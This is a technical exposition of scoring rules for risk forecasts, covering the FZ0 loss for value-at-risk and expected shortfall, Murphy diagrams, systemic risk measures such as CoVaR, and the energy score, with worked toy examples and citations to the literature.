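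Let $v$ be the forecast value-at-risk and $e$ the forecast expected shortfall, with $e\ge v$. With losses counted as positive, Fissler and Ziegel's scores have the form

$$S(v,e;L)=Q(v,L)+H(e)+H'(e)\left[v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\tau}-e\right].$$

Here $Q$ is zero or any consistent score for the value-at-risk alone, such as the quantile score, and $H$ is an increasing, strictly concave function with slope $H'$. Under some regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair has this form, up to a term that depends only on $L$.

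The minimisation formula explains why these scores work. The expected value of $v+(L-v)_+/\tau$ is lowest when $v$ is the true value-at-risk, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, $e^*$. Because $H'$ is positive, this is the best choice of $v$ whatever the forecaster reports for $e$. The part of the expected score that depends on $e$ is then

$$H(e)+H'(e)\,(e^*-e).$$

This is the height, at $e^*$, of the tangent line to $H$ at $e$. Because $H$ is strictly concave, the tangent line lies above it everywhere except at $e$, so the score is lowest when $e=e^*$.

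A common choice is $Q=0$ and $H(e)=\ln e$. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, call the result the FZ0 loss:

$$\text{FZ0}(v,e;L)=\frac{(L-v)_+}{\tau e}+\frac{v}{e}+\ln e-1.$$

The first term is zero unless the loss exceeds the forecast value-at-risk. Dividing the excess by $\tau$ compensates for the rarity of exceedances, and at a tail share of 2.5% it multiplies each excess by 40. The second term penalises a high value-at-risk, since a forecaster could otherwise avoid exceedances by raising it. Inflating $e$ would shrink both terms, so $\ln e$ adds a penalty that grows with $e$. The constant −1 has no effect on rankings.

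With the ten losses and a tail share of 25%, the correct forecast of 2 and 5.6 scores 6.08 if the loss is 9, 2.51 if it is 4 and 1.08 otherwise. The average score is 1.723, the natural logarithm of the expected shortfall of 5.6. The expected score of a correct forecast is always the logarithm of the true expected shortfall, so a riskier portfolio has a higher expected score even with a perfect forecast. Scores are therefore informative only for comparing forecasts of the same losses.

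| Forecast value-at-risk | Forecast expected shortfall | Expected FZ0 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 5.6 (true) | 1.723 |
| 2 (true) | 4 | 1.786 |
| 2 (true) | 8 | 1.779 |
| 4 | 5.6 (true) | 1.794 |

The last forecast has exactly the right expected shortfall but the worst score, because its value-at-risk is wrong. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that joint elicitability allows comparisons only between joint forecasts of the two quantities, so an expected shortfall published without a value-at-risk cannot be compared this way. A forecaster with a full distribution can compute both from the same simulated losses.

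FZ0 penalises underestimates of risk more than overestimates of the same proportion. When the value-at-risk is right, an error in expected shortfall adds

$$\frac{e^*}{e}-\ln\frac{e^*}{e}-1$$

to the expected score. Reporting half the true value adds 0.307, and reporting twice the true value adds 0.193. Patton and colleagues note the resemblance to QLIKE, a standard loss function for volatility forecasts.

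They chose FZ0 because rescaling losses and forecasts doesn't change the differences between scores. Switching from thousands of euros to euros, for example, adds the same constant to every score. If value-at-risk and expected shortfall are both positive, FZ0 is essentially the only member of the class with this property. A positive expected shortfall is a mild assumption at tail shares of 1% to 10%, but FZ0 is undefined for a position that is expected to make money even in its worst cases.

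FZ0 is widely used, sometimes under another name. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, fit many of their models with a score derived from the asymmetric Laplace distribution. This score differs from FZ0 only by a constant, so the two rank forecasts identically.

### Testing one forecast and comparing two

A bank can test a forecast of expected shortfall without a consistent score. It can check whether exceedances occur about as often as they should, and whether the losses on those days are about as large as predicted. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agree that elicitability is irrelevant to such a test, but they show by simulation that the test is little help in deciding which of two models is better.

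In the simulation, each day's return follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changes from day to day. One model uses that day's mean, while the other uses only the long-run distribution of returns, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both models' forecasts are correct given the information used, but the first model uses much better information.

Fissler and colleagues compared two models, one less informed than the other, on 250 days of simulated returns, and repeated this 10,000 times. According to Ziegel (2017), in *Higher order elicitability*, a traditional test of expected shortfall at the 2.5% level put the less informed model in the green zone, a clear pass, in 93.8% of the runs. In 87.2% of the runs, a Diebold–Mariano test on a joint score rejected the hypothesis that the less informed model was at least as good as the other. Real models will seldom be this easy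 to separate, because the better model here can predict half of the variance of returns.

### When the ranking depends on the score

Like the Brier score and the log score, two scores in Fissler and Ziegel's class can disagree about the order of two wrong forecasts. Choosing $H(e)=2\sqrt{e}$ instead of $\ln e$ gives the score

$$\sqrt{e}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{e}}\left[v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\tau}\right].$$

Two forecasts in the table have the right value-at-risk but put the expected shortfall at 4 and at 8. The forecast of 8 has the better FZ0 score, 1.779 against 1.786, but the forecast of 4 has the better square-root score, 4.800 against 4.808.

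The choice of score also affects results in applied work. *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026) finds that models built on extreme value theory, a statistical theory of rare large events, do better under some loss functions than under others, and takes this as a sign of limited robustness. Taylor and Wang evaluate their forecasts with several joint scores, which guards against a result that holds under only one, though these are still only a few of the infinitely many possible scores.

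Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, found a way to check all the scores with $Q=0$ at once. They focus on these scores because $Q$ would put extra weight on value-at-risk. Each is a weighted combination of very simple elementary scores, one for every threshold $\eta$. Leaving out a term that is the same for all forecasts, the elementary score is

$$S_\eta(v,e;L)=\begin{cases} v+\dfrac{(L-v)_+}{\tau}-\eta & \text{if } e\le\eta,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } e>\eta.\end{cases}$$

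One can think of $\eta$ as a risk limit. A trader takes a position if its forecast expected shortfall is within the limit, and otherwise stays out and scores zero. If the value-at-risk forecast is right, the expected score for taking the position is $e^*-\eta$, which is a penalty when the true expected shortfall $e^*$ is above the limit and a reward when it is below.

In the example, the true expected shortfall is 5.6. With the forecast of 4, the trader takes a position that is too risky if the limit is between 4 and 5.6. With the forecast of 8, the trader passes up an acceptable position if the limit is between 5.6 and 8. FZ0 weights each limit by $1/\eta^2$, so errors at low limits count more, and the forecast of 4 is penalised heavily. The weights of the square-root score fall more slowly as the limit rises, so the wider range of errors from the forecast of 8 matters more.

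A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score of each forecast against $\eta$. The curves for the forecasts of 4 and 8 cross at 5.6, so their ranking depends on the weights. A forecast of 3 would lead to the same errors as the forecast of 4, plus further errors for limits between 3 and 4, so its curve would never lie below the curve for 4. The forecast of 4 would therefore be at least as good under every score with $Q=0$.

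With real data the curves are averages over a limited number of days, so a crossing may be due to chance. Ziegel and colleagues therefore test the difference between the curves at each point on a grid of thresholds and correct for the number of tests. They apply the tests to daily returns on the S&P 500 and the German DAX index. A model that uses price movements within the day tends to outperform both a standard volatility model, which uses only closing prices, and a simple method based on the distribution of past returns.

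### MAE and RMSE for risk forecasts

In a simulation, the true expected shortfall is known, so a researcher can measure a forecast's error directly. Sasaki and Omori (2026) do this in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models*, using 50 simulated data sets with 1,000 one-day-ahead forecasts each. They compute the RMSE against each day's true value-at-risk and expected shortfall, which are known from the process that generates the returns. MAE would also work. Both are zero for a perfect forecast, and expected shortfall does not need to be elicitable here because the forecast is compared with its true value rather than with a random outcome.

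Nobody observes the true expected shortfall in market data. If an evaluator replaces it with the realised loss, RMSE is lowest for a forecast of the mean loss and MAE is lowest for a forecast of the median. In the list of ten losses, the mean is 1 and the median is 0.5. The true expected shortfall of 5.6 has an RMSE of 5.65 against the ten losses, while a forecast of 1 has an RMSE of 3.29. The true value has an MAE of 5.28, while a forecast of 0.5 has an MAE of 2.40. A model would therefore score better the more it understated the risk, until its forecast reached the mean under RMSE or the median under MAE.

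The same problem affects value-at-risk. *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) compares ten-day forecasts for the S&P 500 using both backtests and forecasting error measures. If the errors are measured from the daily profit or loss, a small error is no evidence of a good value-at-risk forecast, which should be far from the outcome on most days. The quantile score uses the same data, but its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true value-at-risk.

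Checking expected shortfall only on exceedances lets the forecaster's own value-at-risk determine which days count, so a wrong forecast can pass. With a tail share of 20%, the true value-at-risk and expected shortfall for the ten losses are 2 and 6.5. The losses above 2 are 4 and 9, and their average matches the forecast of 6.5. But a forecast of 4 and 9 also passes, because the only loss above 4 is 9. Sasaki and Omori report a diagnostic that averages two gaps between the forecast expected shortfall and the average loss. The first gap uses only the exceedances, and the second uses the worst share of days whatever the forecast value-at-risk. For the forecast of 4 and 9, the first gap is zero and the second is 2.5. Sasaki and Omori use FZ0 alongside this diagnostic.

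Squared error can recover expected shortfall if every forecast uses the same, correct value-at-risk. Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2024), in *CAESar*, describe a method by Barrera and colleagues that first estimates the value-at-risk and then trains a neural network with squared error to predict how far expected shortfall lies above it. In effect, the method replaces each loss with

$$v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\tau},$$

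whose mean is the expected shortfall when $v$ is correct. For a tail share of 25%, the ten losses become eight values of 2, one of 10 and one of 30, with a mean of 5.6. If $v$ is wrong, the mean is too high. With $v=4$, for example, it is 6.0.

This squared error is unsuitable for comparing forecasters who each supply their own value-at-risk. A forecaster who reported 9 for both value-at-risk and expected shortfall would turn all ten losses into 9 and have zero error, while the correct forecast would have a mean squared error of 71.8. FZ0 ranks the two correctly, with a loss of 1.723 for the correct forecast and 2.197 for the other. Gatta and colleagues' own model, CAESar, also starts with a separate estimate of value-at-risk, but its last step fits both quantities together using the same loss function as Patton and colleagues.

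## Expected shortfall computed from a joint forecast

Expected shortfall is the average of the worst outcomes, so computing it requires ranking the outcomes. Vectors have no obvious ranking, unlike single losses. In the toy table of four hourly prices, scenarios 3 and 6 are the worst for a buyer who takes one unit in each hour, because they have the highest totals. A generator that sells one unit in each hour does worst in scenarios 1 and 4, which have the lowest totals. A battery operator who buys at midnight and sells at 18:00 loses money only in scenarios 6 and 7, where the midnight price exceeds the 18:00 price.

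The forecaster therefore needs a rule $g$ that turns each vector into a single loss. For an investor, $g$ is usually a weighted sum of the losses on each asset. It can also be a maximum, such as the highest price of the day, or it can be a shortage. If the buyer has a budget of 200, for example, the shortage is 39.4 in scenario 6, 31.5 in scenario 3 and zero in the other five. The expected shortfall over the worst two-sevenths of cases is the mean of the two nonzero shortages, 35.45.

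### From simulated vectors to a score

Once the forecaster has chosen $g$, the calculation has five steps:

1. Simulate $m$ vectors from the joint forecast.
2. Apply $g$ to each vector, which gives $m$ losses.
3. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
4. Read off the value-at-risk and average the worst share $\tau$ of the losses to get the expected shortfall.
5. Apply $g$ to the realised vector and score the pair of forecasts against this realised loss.

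With 2,500 simulated vectors and a tail share of 2.5%, for example, the average includes the 62 largest losses in full and the 63rd with half weight.

At a tail share of two-sevenths, the buyer's bill has a value-at-risk of 199.0 and an expected shortfall of 235.45. If the prices turn out to be 40, 50, 45 and 70, the bill is 205. The FZ0 loss, which scores value-at-risk and expected shortfall jointly, is then 5.40.

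This score depends on the marginals and the dependence together, so errors in the two can cancel. Suppose two assets have normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their total has a variance of 3. A normal forecast with the same means, standard deviations of about 1.22 and no correlation also gives a variance of 3. It therefore gives the right value-at-risk and expected shortfall for the total, even though its standard deviations and correlation are wrong.

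An evaluator can isolate the effect of dependence by giving all the models the same marginals. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026) does this for four portfolios of exchange-traded funds over 3,772 days. One model estimates correlations from the past 756 days with equal weights, and another gives recent days more weight. For a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% government bonds, the model that favours recent days had the better average FZ0 loss, −4.203 against −4.166. (The values are negative because the losses are small fractions of the portfolio's value.) For a portfolio spread over eight funds, the equally weighted model was better by 0.014. That gap may be due to chance, but the results suggest that the best model of dependence can vary with the portfolio.

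Estimating a portfolio's expected shortfall does not always require a joint forecast. In the same study, a volatility model fitted directly to the returns of the stock-bond portfolio scored −4.183, between the two joint models. But it applies to only one portfolio, whereas a joint forecast gives a loss distribution for any choice of weights.

### Different forecasts with the same score

Reducing the forecast and the outcome to a single loss does not give forecasters a reason to misreport. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, show that if $S$ is a proper scoring rule, then so is

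$$S_g(F,y)=S\big(g(F),\,g(y)\big),$$

where $g(F)$ is the distribution of $g(Y)$ when $Y$ follows the forecast $F$. If the outcome really follows $G$, the loss follows $g(G)$, and no other loss distribution has a lower expected score.

Their result guarantees strict propriety only if $S$ is strictly proper and $g$ never maps two different vectors to the same value. A sum fails the second condition because the losses (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same total. The table shows two forecasts for a pair of losses $X$ and $Y$, each with three equally likely scenarios.

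| Scenario | Forecast A: $X$, $Y$ | $X+Y$ | $X-Y$ | Forecast B: $X$, $Y$ | $X+Y$ | $X-Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | −2 |

Under both forecasts, the totals are 1, 2 and 3, and each loss is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Every score for the total or for either asset alone is therefore the same for both forecasts, whatever happens. The correlation is also −0.5 under both. But an investor who holds the first asset and has sold the second one short loses $X-Y$. Over the worst third of cases, the expected shortfall of this position is 2 under forecast A and 1 under forecast B. If A is correct, B understates the risk by half.

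Scoring the second position as well solves the problem in this example. Pic and colleagues also show that a weighted sum of proper scores is proper, so an evaluator can add up the scores for several portfolios. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of the variables determine their joint distribution. A few portfolios are not enough to determine it, and FZ0 scores only two numbers from each portfolio's loss distribution.

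Pic and colleagues recommend several simple transformations over a single complicated one, because a forecaster can learn what to improve from a poor score on a familiar quantity, such as total rainfall over a river catchment. They also warn that adding up scores can give more weight to quantities measured on a larger scale. FZ0 largely avoids this problem, since rescaling a portfolio's losses doesn't change the differences in score between forecasts.

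A sum can still hide differences between portfolios that matter to users. The model that favours recent days has the lower total FZ0 loss across the two portfolios described above, by 0.023, but an investor who held only the eight-fund portfolio would have done better with the other model. The score for each portfolio is therefore worth reporting along with the sum.

### Marginal and conditional expected shortfall

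Some questions about risk involve two losses that one cannot simply add up. A bank regulator may want to know how much a bank would lose in a market crash, which the bank's losses combined with the market's would not show. Let $X$ be the market's loss and $Y$ the bank's. The market is in distress when $X$ is at or above its value-at-risk $v_X$. The marginal expected shortfall of the bank is its mean loss in such cases,

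$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X\ge v_X\,].$$

Conditional expected shortfall is the average over only the worst share of the bank's losses in those cases. It begins at a quantile called CoVaR, which is the value-at-risk of $Y$ when $X$ is in distress. (CoVaR is short for conditional value-at-risk, but it is not the conditional value-at-risk that is another name for expected shortfall.)

Suppose distress in the toy table means the two scenarios with the highest 18:00 prices, scenarios 3 and 5. Their noon prices are 74.6 and 57.5, so the marginal expected shortfall of the noon price is 66.05, well above its overall mean of 50.9. Their midnight prices are 37.0 and 23.6, which average 30.3. This is no higher than usual, even though midnight and 18:00 prices have a correlation of 0.40. If conditional expected shortfall covers the worst half of the distress cases, it is 74.6 for noon and 37.0 for midnight.

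Adrian and Brunnermeier originally defined CoVaR using cases in which $X$ exactly equals its value-at-risk. *Nonparametric Inference for Extreme CoVaR and CoES* (2025) points out that this event has probability zero for a continuous distribution, which complicates estimation. Including all losses at or above the value-at-risk avoids the problem and also covers the market's most extreme losses. In *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026) reverse the roles, using a version of CoVaR in which the bank is in distress and the market's loss is the quantity of interest.

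### Why one number cannot score them

Fissler and Hoga (2022) proved in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* that neither marginal nor conditional expected shortfall is elicitable. Ordinary expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own either, but it is elicitable together with the value-at-risk. Marginal expected shortfall, however, is not elicitable together with the market's value-at-risk, and conditional expected shortfall is not elicitable even together with both the value-at-risk and CoVaR.

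A natural attempt at a joint score shows the difficulty. Let $v$ be the forecast of the market's value-at-risk and $\mu$ the forecast of the bank's marginal expected shortfall. An evaluator could add the quantile score $Q$ for $v$ to the squared error of $\mu$ on days of distress:

$$Q(v,X)+\mathbf{1}\{X>v\}\,(\mu-Y)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{X>v\}$ is 1 if the market's loss exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise. Raising $v$ slightly above its true value removes some days from the second term, along with their squared errors. The expected quantile score is almost flat near its minimum, so it rises by less than the second term falls. The forecaster gains by overstating the value-at-risk.

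The joint score for ordinary expected shortfall does not have this problem. It uses the excess of the loss over the value-at-risk, which is close to zero near the boundary, so dropping a loss there barely changes the score. With two variables, however, the market's loss can be at the boundary while the error for the bank is large. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) makes the related point that its method of constructing joint scores does not carry over to CoVaR because each observation is a pair of losses.

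An evaluator can still check a single forecast. If the forecast is right, the market's loss exceeds its value-at-risk on the intended share of days, and the bank's average loss on those days matches its marginal expected shortfall. Both checks are necessary. Dimitriadis and Hoga show why the first is needed with an example for CoVaR. With tail shares of 5% for both the market and the bank, the two losses should exceed their thresholds together on 0.25% of days. Thresholds for tail shares of 10% and 2.5% would give the same frequency, so a test based only on joint exceedances would wrongly accept them.

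Dimitriadis and Hoga designed their tests to be run daily while limiting the total probability of a false alarm over the monitoring period. They applied the CoVaR test to large US banks. In periods of turmoil, including the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, the test rejected forecasts from a model with constant correlations but not those from a model with correlations that change over time.

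### Scores in lexicographic order

Fissler and Hoga keep the two scores separate and compare forecasts in lexicographic order. The first score is for the market's value-at-risk. The second, for the bank's risk, decides only if two forecasts tie on the first. A forecast with scores of (1, 4) therefore beats one with (4, 1). For marginal expected shortfall, the second score can be the squared error on days when the market's loss exceeds $v$. Overstating $v$ no longer helps, because a wrong value-at-risk has a worse expected first score and the second score cannot make up for it. Fissler and Hoga call a functional with such a score multi-objective elicitable.

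With real data, two different value-at-risk forecasts almost never have the same average score, so applying the ranking literally would almost always mean comparing only the value-at-risk forecasts. Fissler and Hoga therefore test the hypothesis that the two models forecast value-at-risk equally well and that the benchmark forecasts the bank's risk at least as well as the new model. They interpret the result with coloured zones.

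| Value-at-risk forecasts | Forecasts of the bank's risk | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| No clear difference | No clear difference | Yellow |
| No clear difference | New model better | Green |
| No clear difference | Benchmark better | Orange |
| Benchmark better | No fair comparison | Red |
| New model better | No fair comparison | Grey |

In the red and grey zones, they recommend using the better value-at-risk forecasts for both models. The models' first scores are then identical, so an ordinary test on the second score is enough.

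Fissler and Hoga applied the method to daily losses on the German DAX 30 index when the US S&P 500 is in distress, with tail shares of 5% for both. The benchmark combined a standard volatility model with a Gaussian copula, which has the dependence of a multivariate normal distribution. The competing model used a t-copula, under which extreme losses coincide more often at the same correlation. The t-copula model scored better, and both results fell in the green zone, with p-values of 2.9% for value-at-risk and CoVaR and 3.0% when the forecasts also included conditional expected shortfall.

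The copula may not be the only reason for the better scores, because the two models also had different marginals. The rival's volatility model allowed gains and losses of the same size to have different effects on later volatility. The evidence is also limited, because the second score uses only the days when the S&P 500 exceeded its forecast value-at-risk. Of the 4,193 days forecast, there were 213 such days under one model and 218 under the other. The DAX loss exceeded CoVaR on only 15 and 16 of them, respectively. In a year of 250 trading days, one would expect about 12 days beyond value-at-risk and less than one beyond CoVaR. Fissler and Hoga conclude that a one-year evaluation period, which banking rules use for value-at-risk, is too short for these measures.

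### Contributions to total expected shortfall

A firm that knows its total expected shortfall often wants to divide it among its business lines or assets. If $S$ is the sum of the losses $X_1,\dots,X_d$ and $v_S$ is its value-at-risk, the contribution of component $j$ is

$$c_j=\mathbb{E}[\,X_j \mid S\ge v_S\,].$$

This is the marginal expected shortfall of component $j$ with the firm's own total in place of the market. For continuous distributions, the contributions add up to the total expected shortfall. In the toy example, the buyer's two worst scenarios are 3 and 6, and each hour's contribution is its average price in those two scenarios. The table compares these contributions with the expected shortfall of each hour on its own.

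| Hour | Contribution to the total | Expected shortfall alone |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 45.75 | 49.50 |
| 06:00 | 57.65 | 64.65 |
| 12:00 | 69.70 | 69.70 |
| 18:00 | 62.35 | 69.30 |
| Sum | 235.45 | 253.15 |

The difference of 17.70 is the benefit of diversification, which arises because the hours do not all have their highest prices in the same scenarios. Noon contributes nothing to it because its two highest prices occur in the two scenarios with the highest totals.

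Koike, Chen and Lin (2024), in *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall*, apply Fissler and Hoga's results to these contributions. The first score evaluates the value-at-risk of the total, and the second can be

$$\mathbf{1}\{S>v\}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(X_j-m_j)^2,$$

where $m_j$ is the forecast contribution. This is the squared error behind RMSE, but restricted to days when the total exceeds its forecast value-at-risk. On those days the target is a mean, so squared error is the right penalty. With the realised prices of 40, 50, 45 and 70, the bill of 205 exceeds the value-at-risk of 199, and the second score is 760. Noon accounts for 610 of this, because its price was 45 and its forecast contribution was 69.70. Had the bill been below 199, the second score would have been zero regardless of the contributions.

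The value-at-risk forecast determines which days count, so Koike and colleagues consider a comparison of contributions completely fair only between models that use the same value-at-risk forecast. Their model takes the value-at-risk and expected shortfall of the total from an existing model and forecasts how the expected shortfall divides among the components. They tested it on an equally weighted portfolio of Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla shares over 1,000 days and report that it outperformed five alternatives, two of which used the same value-at-risk forecasts. At a tail share of 2.5%, however, one would expect only about 25 of those days to count.

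### Simultaneous exceedances

Another way to reduce two losses to one outcome is to ask whether both are extreme on the same day. The forecast is then a probability, and the log score for yes-or-no events applies. *Modeling Joint Tail Risk and Dependence for Cryptocurrencies* (Chen, Koike and Lin, 2026) uses this approach for Bitcoin and Ethereum over 2,039 days from 2020 to 2025, counting a loss as extreme if it exceeds the currency's 1% value-at-risk. If the two currencies were independent, both losses would be extreme on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Under most of the paper's models, this happened on 13 days in less than six years.

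For Ethereum alone, DCC-GARCH-t, a volatility model with changing correlations, did better than all eight copula models on each of four scores for value-at-risk and expected shortfall, but all eight copula models did better on simultaneous exceedances. Their average log scores for these exceedances, multiplied by 100, were between 3.99 and 4.16, against 5.45 for DCC-GARCH-t. For four of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from DCC-GARCH-t excluded zero.

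But the models did not forecast the same event, because each used its own value-at-risk as the threshold. DCC-GARCH-t set milder thresholds, and both currencies exceeded them on 19 days instead of 13. More frequent events raise the log score even if the probabilities are right. The best possible constant probability would score 3.86 with 13 events and 5.28 with 19, a difference nearly as large as the gap between DCC-GARCH-t and the best copula model. The joint scores are therefore weak evidence that the copula models describe dependence better, and Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

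Pic and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here either, because it requires the same transformation for every forecast. A forecaster could set thresholds so extreme that no loss ever exceeded them, forecast a probability of zero and get a perfect score. Fixed thresholds, such as a 10% fall in both currencies on the same day, would prevent this and make the scores comparable.

DCC-GARCH-t also underestimated its own event, with an average forecast of 0.56% against an observed frequency of 0.93%. The copula models were closer, with average forecasts of 0.46% to 0.66% against observed frequencies of 0.64% to 0.69%. Joint probabilities are hard to forecast in any case. Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulations with known true values, using one of their copula models. Its forecasts of each asset's value-at-risk and expected shortfall were off by 9% to 12% on average, while its forecasts of the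 joint probability were off by 36%.

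## The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS from single quantities to vectors. It evaluates a whole joint distribution, including the marginals and the dependence, whereas FZ0 evaluates two numbers computed from a forecast distribution.

### The CRPS in one dimension

Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. For an outcome $y$, the CRPS is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

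where $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. At each level $z$, the squared difference is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most $z$. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all levels.

In the toy table, $F$ rises by 1/7 at each of the seven midnight prices. If the price turns out to be 40, the integral has seven parts:

| Range of $z$ | $F(z)$ | Outcome at most $z$? | Squared difference × width |
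|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 to 16.1 | 1/7 | 0 | 0.204 |
| 16.1 to 23.6 | 2/7 | 0 | 0.612 |
| 23.6 to 30.3 | 3/7 | 0 | 1.231 |
| 30.3 to 37.0 | 4/7 | 0 | 2.188 |
| 37.0 to 40.0 | 5/7 | 0 | 1.531 |
| 40.0 to 44.5 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.367 |
| 44.5 to 54.5 | 6/7 | 1 | 0.204 |

The total is 6.337. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give a second formula, which is equivalent if the forecast has a finite mean:

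$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. For the midnight price, draws are on average 15.13 from the outcome and 17.58 from each other, so the CRPS is again 15.13 − 8.79 = 6.34.

The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of levels $z$ that separate them. A level $z$ separates $X$ from $y$ with probability $F(1-I)+(1-F)I$, where $I=\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$, and separates $X$ from $X'$ with probability $2F(1-F)$. Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves $(F-I)^2$, because $I$ is 0 or 1 and so $I^2=I$.

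The CRPS is also twice the average quantile score over all probability levels, so it evaluates every quantile, including every possible value-at-risk. Some evaluators approximate this average with a few quantiles. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) uses the 19 levels from 5% to 95% in one version of the score, which leaves out the extreme tails.

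### From absolute values to Euclidean distances

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, presented the energy score as a new and very general type of score with the CRPS as a special case. They treated scores as rewards to maximise. As a penalty, the energy score is

$$\text{Energy score}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^{\beta}-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<2,$$

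where $P$ is the joint forecast, $X$ and $X'$ are independent vectors drawn from it, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. According to Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, $\beta=1$ is the standard choice in applications. With a single component and $\beta=1$, the formula is the CRPS.

The expectation $\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^\beta$ measures how far the scenarios lie from the outcome, so we can call it the error term. The other part, the spread term, is half the average distance between two scenarios.

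For the whole toy table and realised prices of 40, 50, 45 and 70, the seven scenarios are on average 35.55 from the outcome. Two independent draws from the table are on average 37.27 apart, so the spread term is 18.64 and the energy score is 16.92. Reshuffling the entries within the columns would change these distances, so the score reflects the dependence between hours, although it often changes only slightly when the correlations are wrong.

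### Why false certainty does not pay

Suppose the midnight price really is equally likely to take any of the seven values in the table. A forecaster who reports this distribution has an expected error term of 17.58, while one who reports only the median, 30.3, has an expected error term of 12.89. With the error term alone, forecasters would score better by hiding their uncertainty. The spread term subtracts 8.79 from the score of the full distribution and nothing from the median's, so the full distribution has the lower, and therefore better, expected score, 8.79 compared with 12.89.

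Subtracting the full average distance between draws, instead of half, would reward exaggerated uncertainty. Suppose the outcome is always 0 and the forecast consists of four equally likely values, $-L$, 0, 0 and $L$. The average distance from the outcome is $L/2$, and the average distance between two draws is $3L/4$. Subtracting the full distance would give a score of $-L/4$, which the forecaster could lower without limit by raising $L$. Subtracting half gives $L/8$, which is lowest at $L=0$, when the forecast is correct.

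To see that the truth always wins, let the outcome $Y$ follow the distribution $Q$, and let $Y'$ be a second independent draw from $Q$. The expected score of a forecast $P$ exceeds that of $Q$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^\beta-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|^\beta.$$

This is half of what *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (Yang, Briant and colleagues, 2026) calls the squared energy distance between the two distributions. The score is strictly proper if the energy distance is positive whenever $P$ and $Q$ differ.

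In one dimension with $\beta=1$, the expression equals $\int (F(z)-G(z))^2\,dz$, where $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of the forecast and the outcome. It is zero only if $F$ and $G$ are the same.

The vector case reduces to the one-dimensional case through weighted sums of the vector's components, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The average absolute value of such a sum over all sets of weights is proportional to the length of the vector. The energy score with $\beta=1$ is therefore proportional to the average CRPS over all these weighted sums. In financial terms, it scores the profit-and-loss distribution of every portfolio. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a forecast that differs from the true joint distribution must also differ from it for some weighted sum, and so it has a higher expected score.

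Leban (2025), in *Energy-Tweedie*, gives a condition that covers the other exponents. For any set of points $z_i$ and any numbers $a_i$ that add up to zero, the sum

$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,\|z_i-z_j\|^\beta$$

must never be positive. If each $a_i$ is the forecast probability of a point minus its true probability, this sum is minus the squared energy distance. The condition holds for exponents up to and including 2, which makes the score proper, and the score is strictly proper for exponents below 2.

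A small example shows why 2 is the limit. Suppose the outcome is always 0, but the forecast gives $-L$ and $L$ equal probability. Its score is

$$L^\beta-\tfrac14(2L)^\beta=L^\beta\,(1-2^{\beta-2}).$$

The correct forecast scores zero. The wrong forecast scores worse when the exponent is below 2 and ties when it is exactly 2. Above 2, the wrong forecast's score is negative, which is better than the correct forecast's score.

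### Links to absolute and squared error

A point forecast's scenarios all coincide, so its spread term is zero. With $\beta=1$, its energy score is then the Euclidean distance between the forecast and the outcome, which in one dimension is the absolute error. Gneiting noted in slides from 2004 that the CRPS therefore allows a direct comparison of point and probabilistic forecasts, in the same unit as the outcome. For example, one model's average CRPS can be compared with another model's MAE.

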